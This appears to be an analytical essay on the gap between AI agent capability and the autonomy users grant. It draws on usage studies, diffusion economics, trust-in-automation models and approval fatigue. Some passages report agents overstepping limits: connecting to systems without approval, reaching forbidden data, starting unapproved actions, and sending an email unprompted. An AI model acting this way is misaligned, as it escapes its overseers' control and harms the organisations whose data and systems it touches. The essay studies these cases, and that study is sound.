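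Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by the end of the period. Yet users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of all prompts, regardless of who was writing the code. They were particularly likely to step in when the agent moved from planning to execution, which is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans. Developers let agents write more of the code but still supervised much of the work. However, these developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The data also exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely.

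### Who reaches 750 sessions

The rise in auto-approve from 20% to over 40% could come from which users stay, rather than from trust building up with experience, as Anthropic describes it. The early part of the curve covers everyone who signed up, while the later part covers only those who stayed. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the rate among those who remain is 20 in 50, so it has doubled to 40% even though nobody changed their behaviour.

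The users at the end of the curve are unusual. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published the study 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day.

How much autonomy people grant seems to depend heavily on the person. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. They had planned to use the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, but people testing the questionnaire found them hard to interpret, so they switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Their sample is not representative. They recruited partly through social media and discarded nearly two thirds of submissions, mostly because people had answered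 too fast.

In the same survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses involved agents with firm limits, visible actions or effects that people can undo.

Some of the apparent growth in trust may also come from users learning how to turn off the default approval requests. Anthropic accepts that its product design may explain part of the shift.

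The study also covers only one company's models, and that company has a stake in the result. An overhang implies that customers could get more from the models they already pay for, and the same study advises policymakers against requiring humans to approve every action. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the result. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold the data on real use. In the pilot it describes, three outside groups designed studies, but Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them only aggregate results.

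The switch to auto mode is better evidence for an overhang than the February curve. A test for unused capability would give the same model more freedom and check whether the results held up. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. This is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the adopters chose to switch and the additional changes may not have been good ones. It does suggest that users lost a lot of running time to the old permission requests. Users approved 97% of those requests, so the requests prevented few actions. The gap between capability and autonomy was therefore smaller than the default settings implied in terms of what agents got to do, but wide in terms of how long they could work undisturbed.

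Permission limits how long agents work, but so does waiting for human input. Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, yet agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in their Claude sessions waiting for a human's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Granting more permission would do little to reduce this delay.

### OpenAI's seven-fold difference

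OpenAI measures its capability overhang by comparing heavy users, at the 95th percentile, with typical users, at the median. The heavy users consume seven times as much reasoning. OpenAI restricted the comparison to people on the same paid ChatGPT plan so that everyone had the same models and tools. Heavy users consumed almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they must also have sent many more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, which the company takes as a sign that the sevenfold figure understates the overhang.

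The ratio of seven compares users with one another, not with what the models can do. It would stay the same if every subscriber doubled their use. It would also stay the same if the models became twice as capable and nobody changed their habits, although the overhang as OpenAI defines it would have grown. OpenAI's employees may also just have more questions that call for long reasoning, because their job is to build AI.

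The amount of reasoning an agent does also doesn't indicate how much autonomy its user grants, since heavy users may supervise closely. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Its typical turn lasts less than a minute. By contrast, an agent that sorts invoices all night may do very little reasoning and run unsupervised.

OpenAI reports that people in leading countries used its more advanced tools, including the coding agent Codex, two to four times as much as people in the median country. It also reports that 19% of paying business users had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. heise online responded that the 19% may work in jobs with no data to analyse.

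The technology analyst Benedict Evans objects more generally that talk of a capability gap is "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (quoted in Willison, 2026), meaning that the company has not yet built something that enough people want. If most people open ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think of a use for it on an ordinary day, the problem may be the product.

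The objection is strong against OpenAI's measure, because the data can't distinguish low use of a capable product from low use of an unhelpful one. It is weaker against Anthropic's overhang, since people who spend half the working week with a coding agent have plainly found a use for it. But at least part of that overhang was due to a weakness of the product. Programmers faced a stream of requests that they nearly always approved, and users had worked around this with their own rules for months before the permission system was redesigned to fix it.

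### Organisations and consumers

Companies seem to be granting AI agents autonomy quickly, and to have less control than they believe. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In 70% of their organisations, AI now makes decisions and takes actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

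Eighty-four percent of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Three quarters had run into at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. Some agents exercised more autonomy than they had been granted. In about a quarter of organisations, an agent had connected to a system without the security team's approval, and similar numbers reported an agent that reached data it should not have seen or started an action that nobody had approved.

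Zorz does not name a sponsor for these figures. The commentary on them comes from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, a security vendor that benefits when customers worry about what their agents can access. Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible. He says organisations struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they give it broad access and plan to tighten the limits once they understand it better, but rarely do so.

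The survey's 70% includes any organisation that has dropped the approval requirement for some decisions, even if staff still check everything else, so it doesn't measure how much freedom agents have. It is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a human appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, which is a share of actions rather than organisations.

Consumers may be much more reluctant, though the evidence is thin. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) describes a poll in which the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they would give an AI model full access to their computer. Security worries led 43% to refuse, and another 27% were not interested. One in four would agree if the system was properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries. Respondents were self-selected, and most voted in February 2026. The question was also about full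 access, the most a person can grant on a home computer, and someone who refuses that might still let an agent book a restaurant table.

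## Measuring the gap as a delay, and what adoption curves add

If users let agents work for 45 minutes when agents can do five-hour tasks, it is hard to say whether that gap is wide. The gap is easier to interpret as a delay, because we can compare users who are eleven months behind what agents can do with farmers or firms that took years to adopt other new technologies.

### Deriving the lag

Let C be the longest task agents can do at a chosen success rate, and G the longest task users let them do unsupervised. Both are in the time a human expert would need. Suppose C doubles every d_c months. The lag, L, is how many months one has to go back to find a C equal to today's G. Going back L months halves C a total of L/d_c times, so

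C × 2^(−L/d_c) = G

and solving for L gives

L = d_c × log2(C/G)

Here log2(C/G) is the number of doublings that separate capability from autonomy.

Now suppose G also grows steadily and doubles every d_g months. Each month, C gains 1/d_c of a doubling and G gains 1/d_g. The distance between them therefore changes by 1/d_c − 1/d_g doublings a month. Multiplying by d_c converts this into months of lag:

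change in L per month = 1 − d_c/d_g

If capability doubles every four months (d_c = 4) and autonomy doubles every eight, the lag grows by half a month every month. After a year, users grant 2.8 times as much autonomy, but the lag is six months longer. If autonomy also doubles every four months, the lag stays the same, and if it doubles every three, the lag shrinks by a third of a month every month. If a team never changes its rules, its lag grows by one month every month. It can grow faster than that only if the team withdraws autonomy it has already granted.

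### The unit decides the answer

Newsroom America gave a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. Five hours of capability is 6.7 times 45 minutes of autonomy, which is roughly the length of the longest turns in Anthropic's February study. That ratio equals 2.7 doublings, so at that rate autonomy lags capability by about 11 months.

However, the 45 minutes are clock time, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. If an agent works five times faster than a human, it does 225 minutes of human work in 45 minutes, and the lag falls below two months.

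The required success rate matters just as much. An agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks 50% of the time would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 55 minutes, if its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does.

| Agent's speed relative to a human | Human work done in 45 minutes | Lag behind the 50% horizon (5 hours) | Lag behind the 80% horizon (55 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 45 minutes | 10.9 months | 1.2 months |
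| 2 times | 90 minutes | 6.9 months | −2.8 months |
| 5 times | 225 minutes | 1.7 months | −8.1 months |
| 10 times | 450 minutes | −2.3 months | −12.1 months |

A negative lag means users already let agents attempt longer tasks than the agents can complete at that success rate. All of these numbers are illustrative. METR gives no exact speed, because it varies with the model, the task and the setup. The 45 minutes also come from one turn in a thousand. The median turn of 45 seconds would give a lag of nearly three years at human speed, but many turns are short because the user asked for something small.

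The trend in the lag is more reliable than its level, because multiplying C or G by a constant shifts the lag by a fixed number of months without changing how fast it grows or shrinks. Researchers who disagree about how fast agents work can therefore still agree on whether users are falling behind, provided that speed stays constant. If agents get faster every year, 45 minutes of running time covers more work each year, so records of clock time understate how fast autonomy is growing.

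The formula also assumes that C has grown at a steady rate, which is a poor assumption for long lags because horizons used to double more slowly. Looking up when agents first reached the level in question is safer. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results that December, had one of 320 minutes. Agents therefore reached 225 minutes between those dates, so the lag in January 2026 was between one and five months.

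Economists use a similar measure to compare countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, defines a country's usage lag as how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as that country does now. In 1994, Vietnam had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. Because the lag is measured in years, it can be compared across technologies as different as ships, telephones and computers. But the usage lag compares use in two countries, while the lag for agents compares use with performance in tests. The lag for agents therefore includes the difference between tests and real work, which users cannot close by granting agents more autonomy.

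### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Much of the economics of diffusion goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of why some parts of the United States switched to hybrid seed much earlier and faster than others. Zvi Griliches measured the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrids each year and fitted a logistic curve to it:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share at time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b sets how fast it rises, and a sets when the rise begins. The curve is S-shaped, with growth slow at first, fastest when the share is half of the ceiling, and slow again near the top. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that Griliches fitted the curve to 132 districts in 31 states, and that it accounted for over 90% of the variation in every one.

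Griliches explained the differences mostly by profit. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land. Farmers in and around Iowa switched fastest. Hybrids made up a tenth of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. The South was later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

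The ceilings varied too. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%, but western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Lawyers who delegate little to agents may be like Alabama's farmers, who were waiting for a version that suited local conditions. Other users may be like the farmers of western Kansas, who stopped short of 100% because going further wasn't profitable. The lag formula converts every difference between C and G into a delay, even those that will never close.

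Edwin Mansfield applied the same method to twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. According to Stokey, it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half the firms to adopt an innovation, and 7.8 years on average. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they required a larger investment relative to the firm's assets. All but one of the twelve innovations involved buying heavy equipment. Turning on auto-approve costs nothing up front, so on this evidence it should spread faster, although reorganising a company around agents may be as big an investment as new machinery.

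### Adoption by imitation

The logistic curve describes how adoption proceeds without explaining why people adopt. Griliches later remarked that it treats time as essentially exogenous, meaning that use rises simply because years pass. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a mechanism in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven kinds of long-lasting consumer goods. As *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* presents it, the equation is

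f(t)/(1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. The left-hand side is therefore the rate of adoption among eventual adopters who have not adopted yet. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that rate that does not depend on earlier adopters, as when people respond to an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest.

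*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 per year, and that 1,000 software teams will eventually let their agents work without approvals. At launch, 1% of them, or ten teams, switch per year. Once 500 have switched, the rate among the others is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 21%, so about 105 teams switch per year. Once 900 have switched, the rate is 37%, but only 100 teams are left, so 37 switch per year. Half the teams have switched after about nine years. If p were tripled, that would take a little over six.

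If p is zero, Bass's equation reduces to the logistic curve. David (2003) explains in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Mansfield had justified that curve by treating news of an innovation as an infection that spreads through chance meetings. These meetings are most likely to pair an adopter with a non-adopter when each group is half of the population.

In these terms, a programmer who turns on auto-approve after reading the manual counts toward p, and one who does so after watching a colleague counts toward q. Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default fits neither, since many users got the new setting without anyone persuading them.

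### Adoption by threshold

The economist Paul David used threshold models to explain why people adopt an innovation at different times. In these models, everyone is fully informed and maximises profit, and each user adopts once the benefit exceeds that user's own cost, which happens sooner for some than for others. David rejected the idea that people adopt late because they are poorly informed. David did not think full information was realistic, but assuming it made it easier to see how differences in profitability cause delay.

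Tractors, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1910, but few farmers bought one before 1920, and adoption continued until about 1960. Stokey describes work by Manuelli and Seshadri that explains this slow spread without assuming farmers were reluctant or ignorant. Tractors save labour, but farm wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s, so horses remained cheaper for many farmers until wages rose sharply.

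Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, write down a threshold rule for AI agents. A user delegates a task if the expected gain from success exceeds the expected loss from failure plus the costs of time and interruption. Leave out those last two costs, and let R be the agent's success rate, v the value of a success and c the cost of a failure. Delegation then pays when R × v is greater than (1 − R) × c, or equivalently when

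R/(1 − R) > c/v

So the odds of success have to exceed the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success. If the two are equal, the agent needs a success rate above 50%. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the agent needs a success rate above 95%.

Combining this rule with METR's logistic curve shows how long a careful user should wait. An agent that does a task at 50% reliability needs another logit(R)/β doublings to reach reliability R, where β is the curve's slope. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the required odds equal c/v, so the wait in months is

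(d_c/β) × ln(c/v)

With a four-month doubling time and GPT-5's β of 0.565, every tenfold increase in the relative cost of failure adds about 16 months.

Suppose the typical team faces a ratio of 10, a sixth of teams face less than 1, and another sixth face more than 100, with the logarithms of the ratios following a bell curve. When the agents' 50% horizon reaches the length of some task, 16% of teams will delegate it. Half will after 16 months, 84% after 33 months, and 98% after 49 months. Adoption follows an S-curve even though no team has copied or learned from another and none has been too cautious. These waits depend on the fitted curve at high success rates, where it is uncertain, and real work is messier than METR's tasks, so actual waits could be considerably longer.

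An S-shaped adoption curve therefore cannot show whether users are imitating one another or crossing thresholds. If imitation dominates, autonomy will keep spreading even if agents stop improving, but if thresholds dominate, it will stall until agents become more reliable or their failures less damaging. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed asked for firm limits, visible actions and reversible effects, all of which make failures less damaging. That fits the threshold account better. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether individual users switch after their colleagues do or after a product improves.

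The two mechanisms also overlap, because profit can speed up learning as well as justify adoption. Griliches thought that farmers doubted the new corn and needed time to be convinced, but noted that a large advantage takes less time to notice than a small one. Expectations complicate the threshold rule further. A firm that expects a much better agent in four months may sensibly wait before it reorganises around the present one, so rapid progress can lengthen the lag.

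### Arrival and depth of use

Over longer periods, technologies have reached new users faster and faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that steamships and motor ships took about a century to reach half of the countries, as did railways, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lag between invention and adoption shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend began well before the digital era.

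Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 41 years. Averages for individual technologies range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure makes adoption look faster than it was, because it counts people within reach of a network whether or not they use it.

These numbers measure the time from an invention to its arrival in a country. They aren't forecasts for agents, because an agent that runs over the internet can reach most countries on the day of its release. We can learn more from what happens after arrival. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the date a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies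 invented before 1990, the delay in arrival was shorter for newer inventions, but the difference in intensity was wider.

The same distinction applies to individual users. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted hybrids on all of his corn land the first time he tried them, and Griliches points out that first-time users became bolder only very late in the seed's spread. Total hybrid acreage grew both because more farmers tried the seed and because those who had tried it planted more. Autonomy can likewise rise because more people use agents and because existing users grant them more of it. Bass's model covers only the first purchase. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is also counted.

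Sign-up counts are also a poor measure of how much autonomy consumers grant to personal agents, which handle everyday tasks such as email and shopping. Someone who asks an agent for dinner ideas counts the same as someone who lets it manage an inbox and spend money. Measuring autonomy would require knowing how many users connect an email or payment account, whether the agent has to ask before it spends, and how much it may spend.

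### Withdrawal and moving ceilings

In the Bass model, adoption can only rise. Users of agents can go back to approving every action whenever they like, and some will after a bad experience or once the novelty fades. Alpay and Alpay model use as the sum of a novelty effect that decays and a practical benefit that grows:

A(t) = N × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

N is the initial use due to novelty, and α is how fast it fades. U is the level that practical use eventually reaches, and β (unrelated to the slope of METR's curve) is how fast it gets there. Suppose 40% of people try an agent because it is new, 60% will eventually find it useful, and the monthly rates are 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β. Use falls from 40% to about 24% in the first three months, then recovers, and passes its starting level after eleven months. Someone who saw only the first three months would conclude that the product was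 failing, while a forecast based only on launch week would be far too high for the second month. Alpay and Alpay tested the model mainly on synthetic data, so it shows only that agent use could dip this way.

The ceiling also moves. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise it, but a constant ceiling fitted almost all areas of the country. A constant ceiling is a much worse assumption for agents, whose horizons double several times while users are still adjusting to an earlier model. A better starting point is to assume that users keep adjusting towards a rising ceiling. If capability doubles every d_c months, it adds 1/d_c doublings a month. If users close a tenth of the remaining gap each month, measured in doublings, the gap settles at 10/d_c doublings, where the two rates are equal. Multiplying by d_c gives a lag of ten months. Under this assumption, faster progress widens the gap between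 capability and autonomy but leaves the eventual lag unchanged, because the lag depends only on how quickly users adjust.

Even a fixed ceiling is almost impossible to estimate early. Suppose 1% of users in each of two groups grant full autonomy today. Both groups follow logistic curves with the same slope, 0.1 per month, but one has a ceiling of 20% and the other 80%. After a year the shares are 3.0% and 3.2%, a difference too small for an ordinary survey to detect. After five years they are 19% and 67%. METR gives the same reason for caution about fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. The early part of the curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

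Forecasters who use an S-curve for agents therefore have to get the ceiling from somewhere else. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) project how exposed 236 occupations will be to AI agents by 2030. They set the adoption ceiling at 92% for the San Francisco Bay Area, 85% for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 78% for New York, based on indicators such as patents, venture capital and industry mix. They project that 93% of the occupations in the Bay Area will cross 0.35, their threshold for moderate risk. But every score is proportional to the ceiling, and the scores they highlight, for occupations such as credit analysts and judges, are only 0.43 to 0.47. If the ceiling were 68% instead of 92%, a score of 0.47 would fall just below the threshold.

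## How users come to trust an agent, and how they lose that trust

Under the threshold rule, delegation is worthwhile once an agent's odds of success exceed the relative loss from a failure. Applying the rule requires knowing those odds, but in practice users have to judge them from what they have seen the agent do, what colleagues say about it and what they think of the company that makes it.

Researchers studied this kind of judgement long before AI agents existed, mostly with industrial plants, aircraft and cars. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's widely cited review of that work, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It separates this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A programmer may trust a coding agent but not use it because it takes too long to set up, or may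 let it run unchecked before a deadline without trusting it. Granting autonomy is a form of reliance, so users can grant an agent more autonomy without trusting it more.

### Experiments in a simulated plant

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. They could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and the plant occasionally developed faults. Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023).

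Trust fell after a fault, most sharply at first and then by smaller amounts over later trials, and it took time to return. Lee and See report that trust recovered after a temporary fault, but that during a lasting one it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. When the automation became more reliable again, trust did not recover fully, possibly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automation working.

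Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation:

T(t) = φ1T(t−1) + A1[P(t) + φ2P(t−1)] + A2[F(t) + φ3F(t−1)] + a(t)

T(t) is trust in trial t, P is the plant's output as a share of its input, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A1 and A2 set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The three φ terms set how much of the previous trial carries over. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

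A simpler equation by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review, makes the arithmetic easier. Leaving out the noise, it is

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n)

where B(n) is how capable the automation seems on occasion n and s is how quickly trust adjusts. Suppose s is 0.1, an agent's work normally earns a 9 out of 10, and one serious failure earns a 0. Trust falls from 9 to 8.1. About half the loss returns after seven clean tasks and nine tenths after 22. Real users probably recover more slowly, because this equation gives good and bad experiences equal weight. Lee and See found that trust tends to follow the worst behaviour people have seen.

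In two similar experiments that Muir and Moray reported in 1996, operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. This can make trust self-sustaining, since people who have stopped looking don't see the occasional fault that would have lowered it.

In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in separate controllers. Both findings are relevant to AI agents, which in METR's tests mostly failed at the same tasks each time. Until users know which tasks those are, the failures will seem random and damage trust more. After that, they can keep trusting the agent with the other tasks.

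People also compare the machine with themselves. Operators preferred manual control when they were confident in themselves and had little trust in the automation. When a car's navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed equally well. An expert may therefore give an agent less freedom than a beginner, partly for good reasons and partly out of overconfidence.

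### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and rejecting automation that would have helped "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and gave up much of their benefit.

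Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. Lee and See add two requirements. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so someone who trusts a weak agent and a strong one almost equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A user with high specificity might let an agent write tests but not change a payment system, and would reconsider that trust after an update.

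*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* notes that people who have not yet seen a machine work commonly assume it is perfect. Lee and See report that such expectations can lead people to stop using automation when it turns out to be imperfect. When automation was unreliable at first and then improved, people still trusted and used it less than its later performance warranted.

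A programmer who gave up on a poor coding agent in 2024 may still distrust much better agents. This distrust can persist indefinitely, because a user who has stopped using agents gathers no new evidence about them. Approval prompts can help somewhat by letting users watch an agent's choices and approve each step without handing over control. But users learn little from supervised steps about what the agent would do alone for five hours.

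### What a clean record proves

Suppose a user wants to learn an agent's failure rate, p, simply by counting failures. If tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run of n successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

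p ≈ 3/n

| Tasks without a failure | Time at ten tasks a week | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 weeks | about 10% |
| 60 | 6 weeks | about 5% |
| 300 | 30 weeks | about 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 6 years | about 0.1% |

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks without a failure, or 30 weeks at ten tasks a week. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 tasks, which adds roughly 17 weeks. Even an agent that fails once in 200 tasks, half the limit the user has set, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

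At least in the worked example above, human trust adjusts far faster than this. After 22 clean tasks, trust had recovered nine tenths of what it lost, while the statistical evidence had barely changed. Adjusting this fast is a mistake if the agent stays the same, because it ignores most of the record, but it makes more sense if the agent keeps changing, since recent tasks are then the best guide to how it will perform.

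The calculation also assumes that the user notices every failure. If users catch only half of them, a clean record of 300 tasks supports an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation less when they trust it, so the user probably checked the later part of a long record least. Repeating one task 300 times also adds little evidence when agents tend to succeed or fail consistently at each task. The 300 tasks have to resemble the range of work the user wants to delegate.

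Users can learn how reliable an agent is much faster by pooling their results. Thirty colleagues who each delegate ten tasks a week can collect 300 results weekly, provided they do similar work and report their failures. Most users rely on reputation, a looser form of pooling that is faster but easier to distort. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect.

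### What happens when the model changes

Eleven weeks passed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so someone who delegates ten tasks a week would have delegated 110. If the record starts over with every new model, this user can never show that the failure rate is below about 2.7%.

If a share w of the old record still counts after each release, the record's size just before a release instead settles at N, where N = wN + 110, so N = 110/(1 − w).

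| Share of the old record that still counts | Effective record before the next release | 95% upper bound on the failure rate, if no task has failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 tasks | 2.7% |
| Half | 220 tasks | 1.4% |
| Two thirds | 330 tasks | 0.9% |
| Nine tenths | 1,100 tasks | 0.3% |

To get below 1%, about 63% of the evidence has to still apply after each release. How much does depends on what the evidence is about. A record showing that backups work, that tests catch bad code and that the agent cannot reach customer data still applies almost in full when the model changes. Knowledge of one model's particular weaknesses is much less useful after the change. A new model with a better average score probably fails less often overall, but it may fail at jobs the old one handled well, which the user has stopped checking.

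Users seem to carry some of their trust in earlier models over to a new one. In the Jellyfish Research data on Claude Code, the longest runs became longer during the early adoption of Opus 4.7 and then shortened. If users had ignored their experience with earlier models, they would have been more careful at first. Instead, they appear to have expected the new model to be better, given it more autonomy, and then pulled back somewhat.

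Users also want to give agents longer tasks as the agents improve, but a record on one-hour tasks is weak evidence about two-hour tasks, even for the same model. If a lone user needs 30 weeks of evidence before each doubling of the permitted length, autonomy doubles about every seven months. If capability doubles every four months, then by the formula for the lag this user falls behind by more than 0.4 months every month. A team of thirty that pools its results needs only a week per doubling, and could keep up even if it required a failure rate of 0.1%, which would take ten weeks per doubling. Lack of evidence can therefore explain a growing lag among individuals and in rare kinds of work, but is unlikely to explain one in a large software company.

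### Habit and fatigue

Users may also grant agents more autonomy because they get tired of approving requests. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later figure is 97%. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself show fatigue, because an attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% of them were reasonable. Researchers need to know whether users reject the bad requests to tell attention from habit.

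*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Rules that they wrote in advance blocked even less of this overreach than asking them to approve each action did. This seems to be partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them.

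Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about agents' permission requests over time. The same share skimmed requests, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would not read anything and just test whether the result ran.

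Salerno and colleagues conclude that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This matters for products that use past approvals to decide what to allow in future. Software that approves routine requests for users relieves the fatigue, but its adoption does not show that users have come to trust the agent.

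Trust also affects how closely people check an agent's requests. In the same survey, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. Respondents were also selective, with 76.6% checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% doing so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data. People who approved requests purely out of habit would not make these distinctions. Anthropic's finding that users rejected plans far more often than single actions also suggests that users are selective.

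These are self-reports, though, from people the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, more than half of whom worked in Sweden or Brazil. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and the survey cannot show whether someone who claims to check deletions really does. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping an agent's reliability fixed and varying how often it asks for approval. The cause is fatigue if people miss more bad requests when there are more requests in total, and trust if they relax only after a run of good results.

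On present evidence, habit probably explains much of the inattention to routine prompts, while people still try to protect the actions they fear most.

### Regret without an error

Users can also lose trust in an agent that has done its job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

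| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop before sending it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

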